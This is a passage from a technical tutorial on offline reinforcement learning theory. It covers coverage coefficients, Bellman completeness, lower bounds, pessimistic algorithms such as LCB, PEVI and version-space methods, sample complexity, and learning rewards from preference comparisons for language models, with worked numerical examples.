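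The weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If each ratio is at most C_A, the product can be as large as C_A^H, and the number of trajectories in Jiang and Xie's guarantee grows in proportion to C_A^H. If a policy makes each token of a 200-token response 5% more likely than π_ref does, the response has a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. To keep the weight below 3, the increase per token could be at most about 0.5%.

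The worst case can exaggerate the problem. Suppose π_ref chooses between two tokens with equal probability at every step, and π chooses them with probabilities 0.525 and 0.475. The largest weight over 200 tokens is again about 17,000. But the average ratio is only 1.0025 per token, which compounds to about 1.65 over the whole response, because almost no response consists entirely of the favoured token. The average ratio grows much faster when π concentrates on particular responses. If every token of a 200-token response has probability 0.9 under π_ref, the whole response has probability about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the policy that always gives it has a coefficient of about 1.4 billion.

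### Shared states, and why text has few of them

Jiang and Xie show that importance sampling can waste data, using a process with one state and two actions. The data come from a policy that chooses between the actions at random. Suppose each trajectory has 20 steps and we want to evaluate the policy that always takes action 1. Only about one trajectory in a million consists entirely of action 1, and importance sampling gives all the others a weight of zero. Yet a typical trajectory contains about ten observations of the reward for action 1, and the policy's value depends only on that reward.

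Occupancy ratios reflect this. Both policies spend all their time in the same state, so the occupancy ratio for action 1 is 2 at any horizon. More generally, when many trajectories pass through the same state, the learner can combine what it has seen after each of them. It then needs records only of the individual states and actions that π would produce, not of whole trajectories.

This helps less with language models, because the state is the whole text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. By the last token, the occupancy ratio is the same product of token ratios that importance sampling uses. Treating the whole response as one action doesn't help, because the ratio for the response is still that product, even though the horizon falls to 1.

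Requiring the data to cover every policy can make the problem intractable. In a tree where each of H steps has |A| possible actions, there are |A|^H paths, and no data distribution can give all of them a probability above 1/|A|^H. The all-policy coefficient is therefore always at least |A|^H. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "coverability" to mean the smallest coefficient that any data distribution could achieve, which is a property of the problem rather than the dataset.

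Some structure in the transitions can make large problems coverable. In a low-rank Markov decision process, each transition probability is an inner product of two d-dimensional vectors, one for the current state and action and one for the next state. Jiang and Xie report that in such a process, some data distribution keeps the all-policy coefficient below |A|·d, regardless of the number of states. With 50,000 tokens as actions, this bound is still large, but it doesn't grow with the length of the response.

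Text also has regularities that density ratios don't capture. Two responses that differ only by an early comma never share a state again, although their rewards are probably almost equal. A model whose features reflect this similarity can learn about one response from the other.

### Realisability and Bellman completeness

Most methods estimate a Q-function to combine information from trajectories that share a state. They choose it from a class F, such as linear functions of some features or neural networks of a given design. Realisability is the assumption that F contains the Q-function to be learned. Realisability and enough data would suffice in ordinary regression, but may not when the problem has several steps.

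Fitted-Q evaluation is a standard way to estimate the value of a policy π. Starting from any f in F, it computes the one-step lookahead for each record, using the observed reward and next state. It then fits a new function in F to these numbers by least squares and repeats the process with the new function.

Consider a process with no rewards, in which state 1 leads to state 2 and state 2 leads to itself. The learner models the value as θ in state 1 and 2θ in state 2. The true values are zero, so θ = 0 is correct and realisability holds. Suppose the data are unlimited, with half from each state. For a current guess θ, the lookahead is 2γθ in both states, and the least-squares fit to it is θ′ = 1.2γθ. With γ = 0.99, the estimate grows by about 19% in every round and goes to infinity, even though the worst-case occupancy ratio is below 2 for a process that starts in state 1. Jiang and Xie credit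 Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) with showing that the method can diverge under such favourable conditions.

The problem arises because the lookahead is equal in the two states, while no function in F except zero has equal values there. The Bellman completeness assumption rules this out by requiring that, for every f in F, the expected lookahead T^π f is also in F. Each regression then has a correct answer in F.

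Another method avoids the repeated fitting by searching directly for a function f that matches its own lookahead. But each record contains only one next state, so the squared difference between f and the observed lookahead includes noise from the transition. Because the amount of noise depends on f, minimising the squared difference favours functions for which the noise is small. The usual correction estimates the noise with a second regression, whose target is again T^π f, so this method also needs completeness.

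Completeness is an awkward assumption because enlarging the function class can break it. In the two-state example, the class containing only the zero function is complete, but the linear class that includes it is not. So a developer who suspects that a model is too simple can't be sure that a bigger network will help. When the problem has only one step, the lookahead is just the reward, and completeness reduces to realisability.

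### The all-policy bound

Jiang and Xie combine these assumptions in a bound for value-based learning. For each policy in a class Π, the learner finds the function f in F with the smallest estimated Bellman error on the data. It then returns the policy with the highest estimated value.

The proof has three steps. First, realisability and completeness ensure that the root-mean-square Bellman error on the data is at most of order V_max·√(log(|F|/δ)/n) with probability 1 − δ, where V_max is the largest possible total reward and |F| is the number of functions in the class. Second, the error in the estimated value of π is exactly the average Bellman error over d^π, divided by 1 − γ. The data only limit the error over μ, so the change of distribution adds a factor of √C_π, where C_π is the worst-case occupancy ratio. Third, since the learner might return any policy in Π, the bound must hold for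 all of them at once. For any comparator π* in Π, the result is

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max/(1 − γ) · √( max_π C_π · log(|F||Π|/δ) / n ),

where ≲ hides a constant and the maximum runs over Π. The tighter coefficients above can replace C_π.

The bound depends on the sizes of F and Π only through their logarithms, and it does not depend on the number of states. The horizon and the coverage coefficient matter much more. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, V_max is 100. If the coefficient is 10 and the logarithm is 20, the bound requires about 200 million records, ignoring the constant, for a gap of at most 10, a tenth of V_max. Doubling the coefficient doubles the number of records.

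The maximum over Π is the most demanding part of the bound. It includes policies that the learner would probably never return, and a single badly covered policy can make the bound useless even when the data contain plenty of optimal behaviour. Bounds for pessimistic algorithms can use the comparator's coefficient instead of the maximum.

### When good coverage is not enough

Because completeness is such a strong assumption, Chen and Jiang (2019) asked whether all-policy coverage and realisability might be enough without it, and conjectured that they are not. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (2021). They constructed a family of problems with two actions, an all-policy coefficient of at most 16, and a class F of only two functions, one of which is the exact Q-function of every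 policy. Any algorithm with fewer than about S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, still has a gap proportional to 1/(1 − γ) on some problem in the family. With 10¹² states, this threshold is about 10,000 samples, up to a constant.

A clinic illustrates the construction. A doctor can treat a patient, for a known reward of 3/8, or refer the patient to a network of specialists, where a cure has a reward of 1. The doctor doesn't know which specialists belong to the network. In one version of the problem, half of all specialists belong and each cures a quarter of patients, so the doctor should treat. In the other, a quarter belong and each cures half of patients, so the doctor should refer.

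The records cover all specialists equally, including those outside the network, who can't receive referrals. Outsiders produce a different outcome, Z, in 3/4 of cases in the first version and 1/2 in the second. Overall, both versions have 1/8 cures, 3/8 Z outcomes and 1/2 failures. Some records show which specialist a referred patient went to. But if there are very many specialists, the same one is unlikely to appear again in the records of outcomes, so the learner can't work out the network's cure rate. The records never show the reward for Z. Foster and colleagues set this reward so that outsiders are worth as much as network members, which is why two Q-functions suffice for the whole family.

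Records of unreachable specialists cause the difficulty. If the data contained only network members, their cure rate would be obvious. Foster and colleagues call including such records over-coverage. A coverage coefficient cannot detect it, because the coefficient increases only when something is underrepresented in the data.

Foster and colleagues prove a second theorem for data collected by running actual policies, which cannot visit unreachable states. The required number of samples is then about the smallest of S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1 − γ)), where C ≥ 64 is the bound on the coefficient. This result is weaker for well-covered problems, because the middle term is only 4 when C = 64 and doesn't reach 1,000 until C is about 320.

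Several stronger assumptions avoid these lower bounds:

- Xie and Jiang (2021) need only realisability if the data cover every possible transition, so that P(s′|s, a)/μ(s′) is bounded for all s, a and s′. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* notes that this "pushforward" coefficient is never smaller than the ordinary one and can be arbitrarily larger.
- Uehara and Sun assume that the learner has a class of transition models that contains the true one, and need no completeness. In the clinic, such a class would need a model for every possible network. The logarithm of the number of models would then grow with the number of specialists, so their result is consistent with the lower bound.
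- For linear Q-functions, Amortila and colleagues bound the error of a standard algorithm under realisability alone. Their coefficient measures coverage in a simplified process that describes how the features evolve. The result concerns the evaluation of one given policy, though, and not the search for a good one.

Foster and colleagues point out that all-policy coverage and realisability are sufficient when transitions are deterministic, because the lookahead has no noise to correct for. Generating a single response is deterministic in this sense, so their construction does not apply to it. But a response is also a path through a tree, where all-policy coverage is impossible for responses of any realistic length.

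## Pessimism: paying only for uncertainty about the comparator

The all-policy bound must hold even when the learner returns a policy that the data barely cover. A pessimistic learner ranks policies by a lower bound on their value. Poorly covered policies tend to have low bounds, so the learner seldom chooses them, and its guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the comparator.

### Lower confidence bounds

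Suppose a clinic has given drug A to 400 patients, drug B to 600 and drug C to three. The true cure rates are 70%, 50% and 30%, but all three patients on drug C happened to recover. A greedy learner, which picks the drug with the highest observed cure rate, gives everyone drug C, and its expected reward is 0.4 lower than if it had picked drug A.

The lower-confidence-bound (LCB) rule subtracts a penalty from each observed average and picks the action with the highest result. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use the penalty

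b(a) = √( log(2m/δ) / (2N(a)) )

for rewards between 0 and 1, where m is the number of actions and N(a) is the number of records of action a. By Hoeffding's inequality, every observed average R̂(a) is then within b(a) of the true reward R(a), with probability at least 1 − δ. With three drugs and δ = 0.05, the numbers are as follows.

| Drug | Records | True cure rate | Observed cure rate | Penalty | Lower bound |
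|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| B | 600 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| C | 3 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The LCB rule picks drug A and loses nothing.

The guarantee has a short proof. Let R⁻(a) = R̂(a) − b(a) be the lower bound, â the chosen action and a* the comparator. If every estimate is within its penalty of the truth, then

R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(a*) ≤ 2b(a*).

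The first inequality holds because R⁻(â) is no higher than the true reward of â, and the second because â has the highest lower bound. The last holds because the estimate for a* is at most b(a*) too low, and the rule subtracts another b(a*). In the example, the gap is at most 0.15. The estimate for drug C is wrong by 0.7, but this error doesn't appear in the bound.

In terms of the three-part decomposition of the gap, the penalty ensures that the learner never overestimates the value of the policy it returns, but the learner may underestimate the comparator's value by up to 2b(a*) instead of b(a*).

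The proof doesn't require a* to be the best action. If drug C cured everyone, the rule would still choose drug A and lose 0.3, and the bound against drug C would be 1.8, which is too large to be useful. But the bound against drug A would still hold. The LCB rule can do nearly as well as any action that has enough records.

The greedy learner's mistake becomes more likely as the number of rarely tried actions grows. If three patients take a drug with a 30% cure rate, all three recover only 2.7% of the time. But if the clinic had tried 100 such drugs on three patients each, at least one drug would have a perfect record about 94% of the time. The LCB rule's bound against drug A would rise only from 0.15 to 0.20, because it depends on the number of actions only through a logarithm.

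Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that this can happen even with excellent data. For any dataset size N of at least 500, they construct a bandit that can depend on N. The best action makes up more than 90% of the data on average, yet the greedy learner has an expected gap of almost 0.3. The LCB rule has an expected gap of order √(C* log(2Nm)/N), where C*, the coverage coefficient of the best action, is 1 divided by that action's share of the data. When C* is at least 2, no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

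When C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the data, and picking the most frequent action gives a much smaller gap. The LCB rule becomes this method when the penalty is very large and the greedy rule when it is very small. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that no single choice of δ makes the LCB rule optimal in both ranges of C*.

### When greedy and optimistic rules do as well

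*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao et al., 2021) shows that in bandits with fixed data, pessimism has no advantage under the usual worst-case criterion. The greedy rule and an optimistic rule that adds the penalty instead of subtracting it are also minimax optimal, meaning that their worst-case gaps are within a modest factor of the smallest any rule can achieve.

A small extension of the LCB proof makes this plausible. Consider rules that pick the action with the highest R̂(a) + c·b(a), where c is −1 for the pessimistic rule, 0 for the greedy rule and 1 for the optimistic rule. If every estimate is within its penalty of the truth, then

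R(a*) − R(â) ≤ (1 − c)·b(a*) + (1 + c)·b(â).

The bound is 2b(a*) for the pessimistic rule, b(a*) + b(â) for the greedy rule and 2b(â) for the optimistic rule. All three are at most twice the largest penalty. No rule can do much better than this on every problem, because three records aren't enough to tell whether drug C is the best drug or the worst.

But the rules do badly on different problems. If drug A is the best, the pessimistic rule loses at most 0.15, while the optimistic rule may choose drug C and has no useful guarantee. If drug C is the best, the optimistic rule chooses either drug C or a drug with a penalty of at most 0.08, so it loses at most 0.15. In that case, the pessimistic rule has no useful guarantee. Optimism suits an online learner, which would soon find out whether drug C works.

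So the case for pessimism depends on expecting the data to cover good policies well. This is often reasonable, for example when physicians prescribe treatments they believe work, but not when the records contain mostly bad decisions. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that, among bandits in which the best action dominates the data, the greedy rule can still have a large gap, while the gap of the LCB rule shrinks at about 1/√N.

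### Subtracting a penalty at every step

When a problem has several steps, an overestimated action at a late step can also mislead the learner at earlier ones, because it makes the states leading there look valuable. Jin and colleagues address this with pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), which applies penalties while it works backwards from the last step. At each step h, the algorithm does the following:

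1. For every state and action, it estimates the lookahead, which is the reward plus the average pessimistic value of the next state.
2. It subtracts a penalty Γₕ(s, a) and clips the result to the possible range, from 0 to H − h + 1.
3. In each state, it chooses the action with the highest remaining value and records this value for use at the previous step.

The penalty must be at least as large as the error in the estimated lookahead, for all states, actions and steps at once, with high probability. Jin and colleagues call such a penalty an uncertainty quantifier.

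The doctor can again either test a patient on the first visit or prescribe a mild drug at once, but outcomes now vary between patients. For tested patients, the matching drug has an estimated reward of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.1. An experimental drug has an estimated reward of 1 but only two records, so its penalty is 0.9. Their pessimistic values are 0.8 and 0.1, so the algorithm chooses the matching drug.

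On the first visit, testing has a lookahead of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.05, which leaves 0.75. Prescribing the mild drug has an estimated reward of 0.3 now and 0.2 later, with a penalty of 0.05 at each visit, which leaves 0.4. The algorithm returns the policy that tests patients and then gives them the matching drug. Without the penalties, it would have chosen the experimental drug.

For every starting state, PEVI guarantees that

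gap ≤ 2 Σₕ E_π*[Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ)].

The sum is over the penalties along the path of the optimal policy π*. If testing and then matching the drug is optimal, the bound in the example is 2 × (0.05 + 0.1) = 0.3, which excludes the penalty of 0.9 for the experimental drug.

The proof follows the LCB argument. The penalties keep every pessimistic value at or below its true lookahead, so the algorithm can't overestimate the value of its own policy. The algorithm also chooses the action with the highest pessimistic value in each state, so the comparator's estimated advantage is at most zero. The suboptimality gap is therefore at most the total underestimate along the comparator's path, which is at most 2Γₕ at each step.

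Jin and colleagues work out the penalty for linear Markov decision processes, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features φ(s, a). The penalty is

Γₕ(s, a) = β·√( φ(s, a)ᵀ Λₕ⁻¹ φ(s, a) ),

where Λₕ is the sum of φφᵀ over the records at step h, plus the identity matrix. β is of order dH, up to a logarithm, where d is the number of features. The penalty is small if the data contain many records in the feature direction of (s, a). When each state-action pair has a feature of its own, it reduces to β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of records of that pair at step h.

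In this last case, if transitions are also deterministic, the bound depends only on how often the data contain the H state-action pairs on the optimal path, even though the learner does not know in advance which pairs these are. The data must also come from the process itself, but whoever collected them may have chosen actions in any way, including by changing the policy in response to earlier results.

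Jin and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better. For any algorithm, there is a linear process and a dataset for which the expected ratio of the gap to Σₕ E_π*[√(φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ)] is at least a constant, so the upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant multiple of β. Using a separate part of the data for each step reduces β from order dH to order √d·H, but each estimate then uses only 1/H of the trajectories.

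### The worst value function consistent with the data

Penalties for individual actions can be too cautious. The policy in the earlier example mixes responses with features (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally, while the data contain only (1, 0). The errors for the two responses cancel, but PEVI gives each response a penalty of at least β, however many records there are. These penalties guard against both reward estimates being far too high at the same time, which is impossible in a linear model.

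The learner could instead penalise whole policies, by estimating J(π) for each policy and subtracting the error bound from the all-policy analysis, which is proportional to √C_π. The LCB argument would then give a bound with C_π* in place of the maximum. This works in a bandit, because C_π depends only on how often each action appears in the data. Jiang and Xie point out that the learner generally can't calculate C_π in problems with several steps, because a policy's occupancy depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

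Version-space pessimism, which Xie and colleagues developed in 2021, gives the same guarantee without calculating C_π. In the form that Jiang and Xie present, the learner has a class F of candidate Q-functions and a class Π of policies. For each policy π, it does the following:

1. It keeps every function in F whose estimated Bellman error on the data is below a threshold. These functions make up the version space of π. The threshold is high enough that, with high probability, the true Q-function of π stays in.
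2. It calculates the value of π according to each remaining function and takes the lowest of these values as J⁻(π).

It then returns the policy with the highest J⁻(π).

J⁻(π) cannot exceed J(π), because the true Q-function is among the remaining functions. It also can't be far too low for a well-covered policy. The function that gives the lowest value has a small Bellman error on the data, and the coverage coefficient limits how large that error can become along the policy's own path. For any comparator π* in Π, the result is

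J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max/(1 − γ) · √( C_π* · log(|F||Π|/δ) / n ).

This is the all-policy bound with C_π* instead of the maximum of C_π over Π. In the earlier calculation, a coefficient of 10 required about 200 million records for a gap of at most 10. Suppose the comparator has a coefficient of 10, but another policy in Π has a coefficient of 10,000. The all-policy bound then requires about 200 billion records, while the pessimistic bound still requires about 200 million.

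The pessimistic bound also requires a weaker assumption about the function class. The all-policy bound requires Bellman completeness for every policy in Π, but the pessimistic bound requires it only for the comparator. Realisability is enough for the other policies, because the proof only uses the fact that J⁻ is a lower bound on their value. This still holds if completeness fails, although J⁻ may then be much too low.

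The lowest value over a version space also accounts for errors that cancel. In the example with two features, every function that fits the data gives almost the same value to the policy that mixes the two responses, so that policy's J⁻ is close to its true value. Jiang and Xie note that the pessimistic bound still holds if mean-feature coverage replaces C_π*, whereas PEVI needs data in every feature direction that the comparator uses.

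### The worst consistent transition model

Uehara and Sun apply the same idea to models of the transition probabilities, in an algorithm called Constrained Pessimistic Policy Optimization. The learner starts with a class of possible models and keeps those that are consistent with the data. In the version that Jiang and Xie describe, it fits a model by maximum likelihood and keeps every model that fits almost as well. It then returns

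π̂ = the policy with the highest value of min J_M(π), where the minimum is over the remaining models M.

For example, suppose treating a patient directly earns a reward of 0.5 in every plausible model. A referral earns 1 if the patient reaches a specialist and 0 otherwise, and the probability of reaching a specialist ranges from 0.3 to 0.9 across the plausible models. The worst-case value of a referral is 0.3, so the learner treats the patient directly.

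The guarantee has the same form as the one for version spaces, but the logarithm of the number of models replaces log(|F||Π|). The number of policies doesn't matter because the learner fits the models without using any policy. Uehara and Sun can therefore compare the learned policy even with policies whose actions depend on the whole history. Their main assumption is that the model class contains the true transition model. They acknowledge that researchers usually consider this stronger than realisability for Q-functions. A transition model has to predict every feature of the next state, including features that don't affect the reward.

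Known structure in the transitions can reduce the coverage requirement. In a factored process, the state consists of several variables, such as a patient's symptoms, and each variable changes according to a few of the others. Suppose there are ten independent variables and the comparator produces some value of each one 1.5 times as often as the data do. The density ratio for the complete state can then reach 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Uehara and Sun compare the variables one at a time, so their coefficient would be about 1.5 here. For low-rank processes, their coefficient is the relative condition number for the true features, even though the learner doesn't know those features.

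### Which worst case to guard against

All these methods maximise the lowest plausible reward, which is different from minimising the largest plausible suboptimality gap. In an earlier example, one response had a known reward of 0.5 and another, missing from the data, had a reward of either 0 or 1. A pessimistic learner always gives the known response and has a gap of 0.5 if the other response is better. A learner that chooses by coin toss has an expected gap of 0.25 in both cases. Without pessimism, the policy with the highest reward also has the smallest gap, because the optimal reward is a constant. Jiang and Xie explain that with pessimism these can be two different policies, because the optimal reward varies between plausible models.

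A pessimistic learner can also choose a policy that is worse than π_ref, the policy that collected the data. Suppose two models are plausible. In the first, π_ref has an expected reward of 0.4 and a new policy has 0.5. In the second, π_ref has 0.9 and the new policy has 0.6. The learner chooses the new policy because its worst-case expected reward is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for π_ref. If the second model is true, the new policy's expected reward is 0.3 lower than that of π_ref.

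Jiang and Xie describe a remedy by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) that maximises the worst-case value of J(π) − J(π_ref) instead. π_ref scores zero in every model, so the chosen policy scores at least zero in its worst case, and is at least as good as π_ref whenever the true model is among the plausible ones. The bound on the gap remains similar as long as the data also cover π_ref, which they do if π_ref collected them.

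### How many records are necessary

For processes with a small number of states, theorists know almost exactly how much data the problem requires. In this tabular setting, the learner makes separate estimates for every state and action. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that a pessimistic form of value iteration finds a policy with a gap of at most ε from about

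H³ · S · C* / ε²

trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here H is the horizon, S is the number of states and C* is the largest occupancy ratio of the optimal policy. (They count single transitions, of which each trajectory contains H, so the power of H in their statement is 4.) They also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do better on every such problem by more than constants and logarithms. For discounted processes, the corresponding number of transitions is SC*/((1 − γ)³ε²).

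The formula doesn't include the number of actions, but C* can depend on it. If the data come from uniformly random choices among ten actions, C* is at least 10. The transition probabilities may differ at each of the H steps, so the learner must estimate H sets of them.

Earlier pessimistic algorithms had the right dependence on S and C* but needed more data for long horizons. In the discounted setting, the bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 10,000 when γ = 0.99. For a finite horizon, Xie and colleagues used variance reduction to lower the power of H, but their bound reaches the optimal rate only for very large datasets. The table compares the bounds that Li and colleagues list, measured in transitions. The last column uses H = 20, S = 1,000, C* = 5 and ε = 1, when the largest possible reward is 20.

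| Method | Transitions | Optimal once the data exceed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration with Hoeffding penalties | H⁶SC*/ε² | never | 320 billion |
| Value iteration with variance reduction | H⁴SC*/ε² + H^6.5·SC*/ε | H⁹SC* | 1.4 trillion |
| Q-learning with variance reduction | H⁴SC*/ε² + H⁵SC*/ε | H⁶SC* | 17 billion |
| Value iteration with Bernstein penalties | H⁴SC*/ε² | any size | 0.8 billion |

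The last row is the result of Li and colleagues. A Hoeffding penalty allows for the whole range of values the next state could have, while a Bernstein penalty depends on their estimated variance, which is often much smaller. For instance, if a drug almost always leads to the same state, the value of the next state hardly varies, so a few records are enough to estimate it.

Even at the optimal rate, this example requires 40 million trajectories, and the number grows in proportion to S. The rate is therefore of little use in problems where states seldom repeat. The bounds for function classes and model classes do not depend on S, but they require realisability and, in most cases, Bellman completeness.

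### Computing the bounds in practice

The methods with the best guarantees are also the hardest to run. To apply version-space pessimism literally, a learner would have to examine every policy in Π and find its worst consistent value function. Xie and colleagues give a more practical algorithm, PSPI. It starts with a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random and repeats two steps:

1. It finds the worst consistent value function f for the current policy.
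2. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η·f(s, a)), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

After K rounds, PSPI returns a mixture that picks one of the K policies at random at the start of each trajectory. The updates must be gradual because f depends on the policy. If the algorithm switched at once to the action with the highest value under f, the worst-case function would change, and the new policy might have a low value under it. The updates add an error that shrinks like √(log|A|/K), where |A| is the number of actions. PSPI also needs Bellman completeness for every policy it might produce, so it loses some of the advantage of the original method.

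When the value functions are linear in known features, finding the worst consistent one is a convex quadratic problem, which is easy to solve. With neural networks it becomes a minimax problem, because the estimate of the Bellman error contains a second regression. Jiang and Xie report some successes with such problems but describe them as difficult to tune. A practical version of PSPI by Cheng and colleagues (2022) returns to ordinary value updates, which invalidates the guarantee. These updates fit the values of later steps first and then hold them fixed, so requiring the lowest possible total value has little effect on them.

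PEVI is easier to combine with a neural network, since it needs only a regression at each step. But the penalty is difficult to compute, because there is no reliable formula for a network's error at a particular state and action. A common heuristic treats the network's last layer as the features φ and applies the linear formula. According to Jiang and Xie, this also breaks the guarantee.

A penalty that is too small can bring back the original problem. In the example with three drugs, suppose the learner gives drug C a penalty of 0.3 instead of 0.89. Drug C's lower bound is then 0.7, above drug A's 0.6, so the learner chooses drug C, as the greedy rule did. Setting all the penalties very high would prevent this, but it would also weaken the guarantee, which contains twice the comparator's penalty. The learner would then just choose the most frequent actions.

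Uehara and Sun also propose a method without explicit penalties. It samples a transition model from a Bayesian posterior, improves the policy slightly under that model, and repeats. Its guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over problems drawn from the prior, not for each problem.

Many practical algorithms penalise the learned policy for moving away from π_ref, usually with the KL divergence, instead of estimating uncertainty. Jiang and Xie give two reasons why this is a poor substitute. The penalty controls the ratios of action probabilities but not the coverage of states, and the KL divergence responds only weakly to very large ratios, unlike the χ²-divergence.

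PSPI and PEVI also assume that the learner can set the action probabilities separately in each state. The learner can't do this when the policy is a single network with limited capacity, because a change that improves the network's choices in one state may worsen them in another. To make the right trade-off, the learner would need to know how often the comparator visits each state, and it can't learn this from the data. Jiang and Xie describe efficient pessimistic learning with such policies as an open problem. A language model is a policy of this kind, since the same parameters determine its responses to every prompt.

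## Preference data: from comparisons to a bound on the policy

The guarantees for pessimistic learning assume that the dataset contains rewards. A comparison shows only which response won, so the learner must infer differences in reward from wins and losses. This changes what the data must cover and adds to the bounds a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

### Coverage of pairs

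Suppose a developer merges two datasets for the same prompt. In one, judges compared responses A and B from an old model. In the other, they compared C and D from a new model. If the datasets are equally large, each response makes up a quarter of the data, so the policy that always gives C has a coverage coefficient of 4. That would be good coverage if the rewards were observed. But nobody compared the old model's responses with the new model's, so adding 10 to the rewards of both C and D would not change any preference in the data. The learner can't tell which model gave the best response, however many of these comparisons it has.

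Comparisons between B and C would solve this problem. When responses have nothing in common, Zhu and colleagues require only that the comparisons connect all of them, directly or through other responses. Indirect connections require more comparisons, though. If the comparisons are split equally among A and B, B and C, and C and D, the estimated difference between A and D combines the errors from all three pairs. When all the rewards are close, the learner needs nine times as many comparisons for the same accuracy as it would if every judge had compared A with D.

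### Lopsided comparisons and the reward range

A comparison is most informative when either response could win. If the true difference in reward is z, the variance of the estimated difference after N comparisons is roughly

(2 + e^z + e^(−z)) / N.

To estimate the difference z with a standard error of 0.2, the learner needs about 100 comparisons when z = 0, about 3,800 when z = 5, and about 550,000 when z = 10. At z = 10, the worse response wins only about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the learner can hardly distinguish a difference of 10 from one of 12 until the worse response has won several times.

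This matters when the learner has to compare responses indirectly, but not when it only has to identify the better of the two responses that were judged, since a few lopsided comparisons are enough for that. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 10, 6 and 0, and judges have compared A with C and B with C 100 times each. In about 78% of such datasets, A and B both win every comparison. The learner then has no evidence that A is better than B, although choosing B instead of A lowers the reward by 4. If the judges had compared A with B directly, A would have won about 98% of the time.

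Theorems usually allow for the worst case. If R is the largest possible difference between two rewards, the bounds contain the factor

κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R),

which is about 9.5 for R = 2 and about 22,000 for R = 10. The number of comparisons in the bounds grows with κ².

### Estimating a linear reward

Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, r(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a). For a language model, φ(s, a) could be the output of the network's second-to-last layer. They hold these features fixed, whereas InstructGPT's developers kept training them. They also assume that the feature vectors have length at most L, that the weight vector θ has length at most B, and that the weights sum to zero. The last condition fixes the arbitrary level of the reward when every response has its own feature.

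For comparison i, let xᵢ be the feature vector of one response minus that of the other. The data enter the analysis through the matrix

Σ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

which replaces the average of φφᵀ that appears when rewards are observed. If θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate and θ* the true weight vector, then √((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ*)) is the root-mean-square error in the predicted reward differences over the compared pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this error is at most

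ε = C·κ·√( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ),

where C is a constant. (When the comparisons leave some direction of the feature space untested, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ and a corresponding term to the bound.)

The proof compares the curvature of the likelihood loss with its slope at the true weights θ*. The loss has curvature at least 1/κ in every direction covered by the comparisons, so it grows at least quadratically as θ moves away from its minimum. The slope at θ* is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, with size of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n). The distance from θ* to the minimum is therefore at most about κ times the size of this slope.

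Here R = 2LB, because each reward lies between −LB and LB. The lemma's statement has LB in the exponent, but the proof derives 2LB, which is the value to use.

The bound also contains the matrix Σ and the factor κ when judges rank several responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT. According to Zhu and colleagues, splitting a ranking of nine responses into 36 pairs still works, but n in the bound is the number of rankings, not pairs, because the 36 outcomes are not independent. When n is large, maximising the likelihood of the whole ranking gives a smaller variance than splitting it into pairs.

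### The pessimistic policy

Zhu and colleagues then apply pessimism to this estimate. Let φ̄_π be the average feature vector of the responses that policy π gives. The learner returns the policy with the highest value of

θ̂ᵀ(φ̄_π − v) − ε·√( (φ̄_π − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ̄_π − v) ),

where v is a fixed vector that the learner chooses. This is the lowest value of θᵀ(φ̄_π − v) over all weight vectors that fit the data about as well as θ̂. By the same argument as for the lower-confidence-bound rule,

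J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2ε·√( (φ̄_π* − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ̄_π* − v) ).

If the square root is bounded and κ is fixed, the gap is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n). The comparator may be any policy, as in the other pessimistic bounds.

The vector v has no counterpart in the earlier bounds. Subtracting it shifts every policy's estimated reward by the same amount, so it changes the penalties but not the ranking of the estimates. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). All comparisons are between these two, so they give information only about the second feature's weight. With v = 0, both responses get an infinite penalty because both include the first feature, whose weight is unknown. With v = (1, 0), the penalty depends only on the difference between the responses, which can be estimated from the data. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to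 the most common feature vector in the data.

With d = 100, δ = 0.05 and the square root in the bound equal to 2, a gap of at most 0.1 requires about 4 million comparisons if rewards differ by at most 2, and about 20 trillion if they can differ by 10, ignoring constants. The second number is probably far too high for most datasets, because the proof treats every comparison as if the rewards differed by the maximum allowed. The agreement rate among InstructGPT's contractors corresponds to a typical difference of about 1.6, for which the factor is about 7, compared with 22,000 for a difference of 10.

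Zhu and colleagues also prove that, once n is large enough, every algorithm has a gap of at least order Λ√(d/n) on some problem where the square root (with v = 0) is at most Λ. This lower bound matches the upper bound in d, n and Λ, but it does not show that the exponential factor is necessary, because the problems in the proof all have a small reward range.

### Why the greedy policy can fail at every sample size

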